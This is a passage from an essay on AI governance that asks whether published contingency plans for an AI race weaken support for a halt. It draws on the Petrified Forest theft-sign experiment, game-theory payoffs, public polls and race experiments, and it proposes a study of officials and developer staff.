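| Many past visitors have removed the wood | Descriptive | 19 of 240 (7.9%) |

Wood disappeared almost five times as fast beside the sign about past thefts as beside the sign asking people not to steal. Compared with the other three signs combined, the first did significantly worse and the second significantly better.

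This is weaker support for the normalization argument than it looks. The most important comparison is between telling visitors that many people steal and telling them that most people don't, and that difference, 7.9% against 5.0%, was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no path without a sign, so the sign about past thefts may have encouraged stealing or may only have discouraged it less than the others did. Smithsonian Magazine's *Another Weird Facet of America’s Strangest National Park* therefore overstates the result in reporting that such messages led people to take more wood. The researchers also counted stolen pieces rather than thieves. The best and worst signs differed by only 14 pieces, and one family could have taken several of those.

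Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* tested a sign, a signed pledge and a uniformed volunteer in the same park. It found a theft rate of 2.1% with none of them in place, which is lower than the rate for three of the four signs above. Perhaps even a polite sign gives people the idea of taking wood, but the two studies may not have measured theft in the same way.

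Research outside AI gives some support to the idea that describing a behavior as common encourages it. In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) found that hotel guests were more likely to reuse their towels when a sign said that most guests did so than when it made the usual appeal to protect the environment. The sign worked best when it described guests who had stayed in the same room. These guests were copying good behavior, though, and people may not be equally inclined to copy bad behavior.

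Cialdini and colleagues mention an alcohol program that more closely resembles a contingency plan. Junior high school students practiced what to do if classmates kept urging them to drink. Afterward, they thought drinking was more common among their peers than they had before. Preparing for a bad situation apparently made it seem more normal, and halt advocates expect Buck Shlegeris's advice to ten insiders to have the same effect. But the finding is about the students' beliefs and doesn't show whether they drank more.

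### Visitors and rangers

A plan that calls reckless development both likely and unacceptable sends both signals. None of the four signs did this clearly, but the park's own sign did, since it called the thefts vandalism and put the losses at 14 tons a year. Cialdini and colleagues modeled their least effective sign on messages of this kind, and their theory implies that the effect of such a message depends on which signal gets more attention. If so, AI 2040 should do less harm than Shlegeris's post, because its preference for a slowdown is harder to miss.

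Cialdini and colleagues advise campaigners to present bad conduct as both rare and wrong. A planner can't honestly say that racing is rare among the leading developers, but can say that many people object to it. The towel study suggests that an AI company's staff will care more about their colleagues' views than the general public's. Citing these objections could therefore backfire. Many people signed the July letter on pacing AI development, but a Google DeepMind employee who learns how few colleagues signed it may conclude that objecting is unusual.

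Results from the park may not apply to companies and states. A visitor who pockets a piece of wood acts alone, on impulse and for a small gain, whereas a developer that speeds up its work needs staff, investors and computing power, and many people have time to argue about the decision. Visitors also know little about what earlier visitors did, so they can learn something new from a sign. AI companies constantly watch each other, and states monitor each other through intelligence agencies, so they probably learn less from a description of a race.

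Companies also have a competitive reason to react to each other. A developer that slows down while others race may lose customers and influence, whereas a park visitor gains nothing by stealing faster when others steal. A plan that predicts a race could therefore change a company's strategy without changing anyone's standards, and the park experiment can't show how large that effect would be.

The most important difference may be that officials are more like park rangers than like visitors. News of widespread theft might tempt a visitor to steal, but it gives a ranger a reason to patrol. The Petrified Forest's reported losses put it on a list of the ten most endangered national parks in the United States, which presumably brought it some attention and help. A contingency plan could likewise make a developer's staff more willing to race and a legislator more willing to stop them, so its total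 effect would depend on who reads it.

The thefts also hold a lesson for people who describe a crisis, because park officials may have spent years publicizing a crime wave that they had imagined. For decades, they said that the park lost 12 tons of wood a year. Route 66 News' *Petrified Forest pilfering tale is fiction* reports that the true figure is unknown but far lower, and that photographs show the most popular areas largely unchanged. The Durango Herald adds that no real studies supported the claim.

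### Talk of a race with China

Some researchers think Washington has imagined a race with China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one, and listed cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict among the possible harms. They also suggested that researchers describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration. The paper argued that race talk might have harmful effects but did not measure whether it had.

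Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop the argument with some simple game theory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task.) Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They revise the payoffs as follows:

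| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 1 |

The conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is correct only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. On these payoffs, a country never loses by racing, and it gains if its rival races, so it should race if it sees any chance that its rival will.

But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to have its own benefits. Suppose these raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3 − 2*q*, so racing is better only if *q* is above 50%. A persuasive forecast that raised a government's estimate of *q* from 45% to 55% would change its best choice, but a rise from 10% to 20% would not. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how predicting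 a race could help cause one, and why the same prediction might be harmless at another time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country's own decision to race is especially likely to have this effect, because it persuades the rival that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they did not believe an AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talented people still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many leading models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If he is right, planners should be careful about treating a Chinese race as a fact. The race among American companies is much harder to dismiss,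 since their own employees complain about it.

Most of the people promoting the idea of an AI race in Washington do not write contingency plans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies pushing it in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials using it to justify light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. This shows that the race is a popular argument against regulation, but not that it changes minds, since people who already oppose regulation will use whatever argument is available. Cruz was also recommending a race, whereas AI 2040 describes one with a warning.

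### Experiments on races

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), which predates the current plans, tested whether messages about a race change opinions by randomly assigning Americans to read different short articles about an AI arms race. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. A third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

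The official's call to race had little effect on opinions. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. This fits the planners' view that hearing about a race can make people less willing to join it if the message stresses the danger. But the researchers told every participant, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They therefore tested the effect of praising or condemning a race, not of mentioning one for the first time.

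No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied whether people read about a race and then measured their support for regulation or a pause. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers several countries, varied the policies instead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered American voters wanted stricter rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China. A Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters clearly still support caution when a question mentions China. But everyone in each poll saw the same question, so support might have been even higher without that mention.

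Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a race instead of describing one to them. They paired 338 participants, who each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

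Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, this nearly doubled the odds. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful than players who were behind.

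Because the researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, another team should check them. In the game, the risk fell on the player who took it, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone. Even so, the results suggest that people in a race respond strongly to what their rivals do. If developers do too, a contingency plan probably adds little to the pressure they already feel.

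A direct test also found no support for critics' worry that talk of human extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes. According to DIZH, a digitalization program in Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Concern about present harms stayed high even after people read dramatic warnings. This doesn't show that contingency plans are harmless, but it is a good reason to test plausible claims about how audiences will react before acting on them.

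### What happened while the plans spread

Polls from 2026 show no sign of a collapse in the share of US adults who think AI is developing too fast, which would be surprising if contingency plans had badly weakened political will. Before AI 2040 came out in July, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll, put it at 64% in October, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the small changes mean little.

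Governments and companies also took some steps toward coordination that autumn:

| Event | What it achieved | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary safety commitments; six companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year | Any duty to slow down |
| US–China talks, November | President Trump said that both sides wanted some "joint guardrails"; China spoke of keeping AI under human control | Details of the guardrails |
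| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk; the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign |

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) is the source on the companies' auditors, Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) on the talks, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) on Paris. The accord's full name refers to "Super Intelligence", but the Trump administration uses that term for all AI.

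These events count against the claim that contingency plans make coordination impossible, but few halt advocates go that far. They can say that governments would have done more if fewer experts had explained how to live with a race. They can also point out that a developer could honor all these commitments and still race. An accord that asks a company to hire an auditor while it builds superintelligence is roughly what one would expect from governments that had come to regard the race as normal. If regulation follows company practice, the audits may one day become law, but requiring them would not pause development.

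A planner can argue the opposite, that scenarios such as AI 2027 alarmed officials enough to start them talking. The dates fit both accounts, as well as a third in which the plans made little difference and events caused most of the change. One was the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, whose victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy held around then to test arguments for regulating AI. In the first round, participants treated warnings about future dangers as conjecture. The warnings became much more persuasive when the consultants replaced references to famous technology executives with an account of the break-in. Focus groups are small and these had no control group, but the break-in horrified people who had never heard of it, and it is more likely to have changed public opinion than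 a technical supplement about Plan C.

Strong public concern doesn't guarantee an agreement either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty could therefore fail because of a lack of demand in the two countries that matter most, even if contingency plans had no effect.

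### A study of contingency plans

No published study appears to isolate the effect of publishing a contingency plan. Researchers could come closer to isolating it with an experiment on the two audiences that matter most, officials and developers' staff. They would randomly assign members of each audience to read a contingency plan, the same plan with a prominent call to halt, or a neutral text of the same length, perhaps a history of computer chips.

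The researchers would then ask what chance of catastrophe participants would accept from a new AI system, and which policies they supported, such as a halt, a verified slowdown or a competitor clause. They should also ask participants how many of their colleagues would support a halt, since a plan might change their estimate without changing their own opinions. A second round of questions a month later would show whether participants remembered the plan but forgot the call to halt.

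If reading the plan reduced support for a halt and adding a call to halt restored it, planners could solve the problem by including the call. If support fell even with the call, halt advocates would have much better evidence for their objection than they have now. If the plan raised support, halt advocates should want more such plans. A fourth group that read only the call would make the study more useful, because planners may actually be choosing between publishing a plan with a call and publishing the call alone.

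Participants' statements about themselves may be unreliable. After the experiment in the Petrified Forest, Cialdini and colleagues told the park's managers that signs about theft worked badly. The managers kept their message because visitors had told rangers that hearing about the thefts would make them less likely to steal. A study of contingency plans should therefore give participants a chance to act. Staff could decide whether to sign a letter to their employer, and officials whether to request a briefing on how to verify a halt.

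The main difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose that half the participants who read the neutral text would support a halt. With 1,000 people in three equal groups, a standard test would reliably detect only a change of about 11 percentage points or more. CeSIA's head estimates that the world has at most about 1,000 highly influential policymakers, so even if all of them took part, the study could easily miss a five-point change. Researchers could recruit legislative aides and junior civil servants instead, though they may react differently from the people they work for.

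Staff at many developers have already read several contingency plans, and one more may not affect them. They also talk to each other, so someone in the neutral group might hear about the plan. Researchers could reduce these problems by enrolling new employees, who are less likely to know the arguments, and by assigning whole teams to the same text.

Even a large, careful study could not measure how much a plan reduces the chance of coordination, which the break-even calculation requires. If a plan made 5% of officials less willing to support a halt, the chance of an agreement might not change, or it might fall sharply if those officials included the few whose consent was essential. But the study could show whether the effect on readers is large or small and in which direction it goes, which both sides can now only guess.
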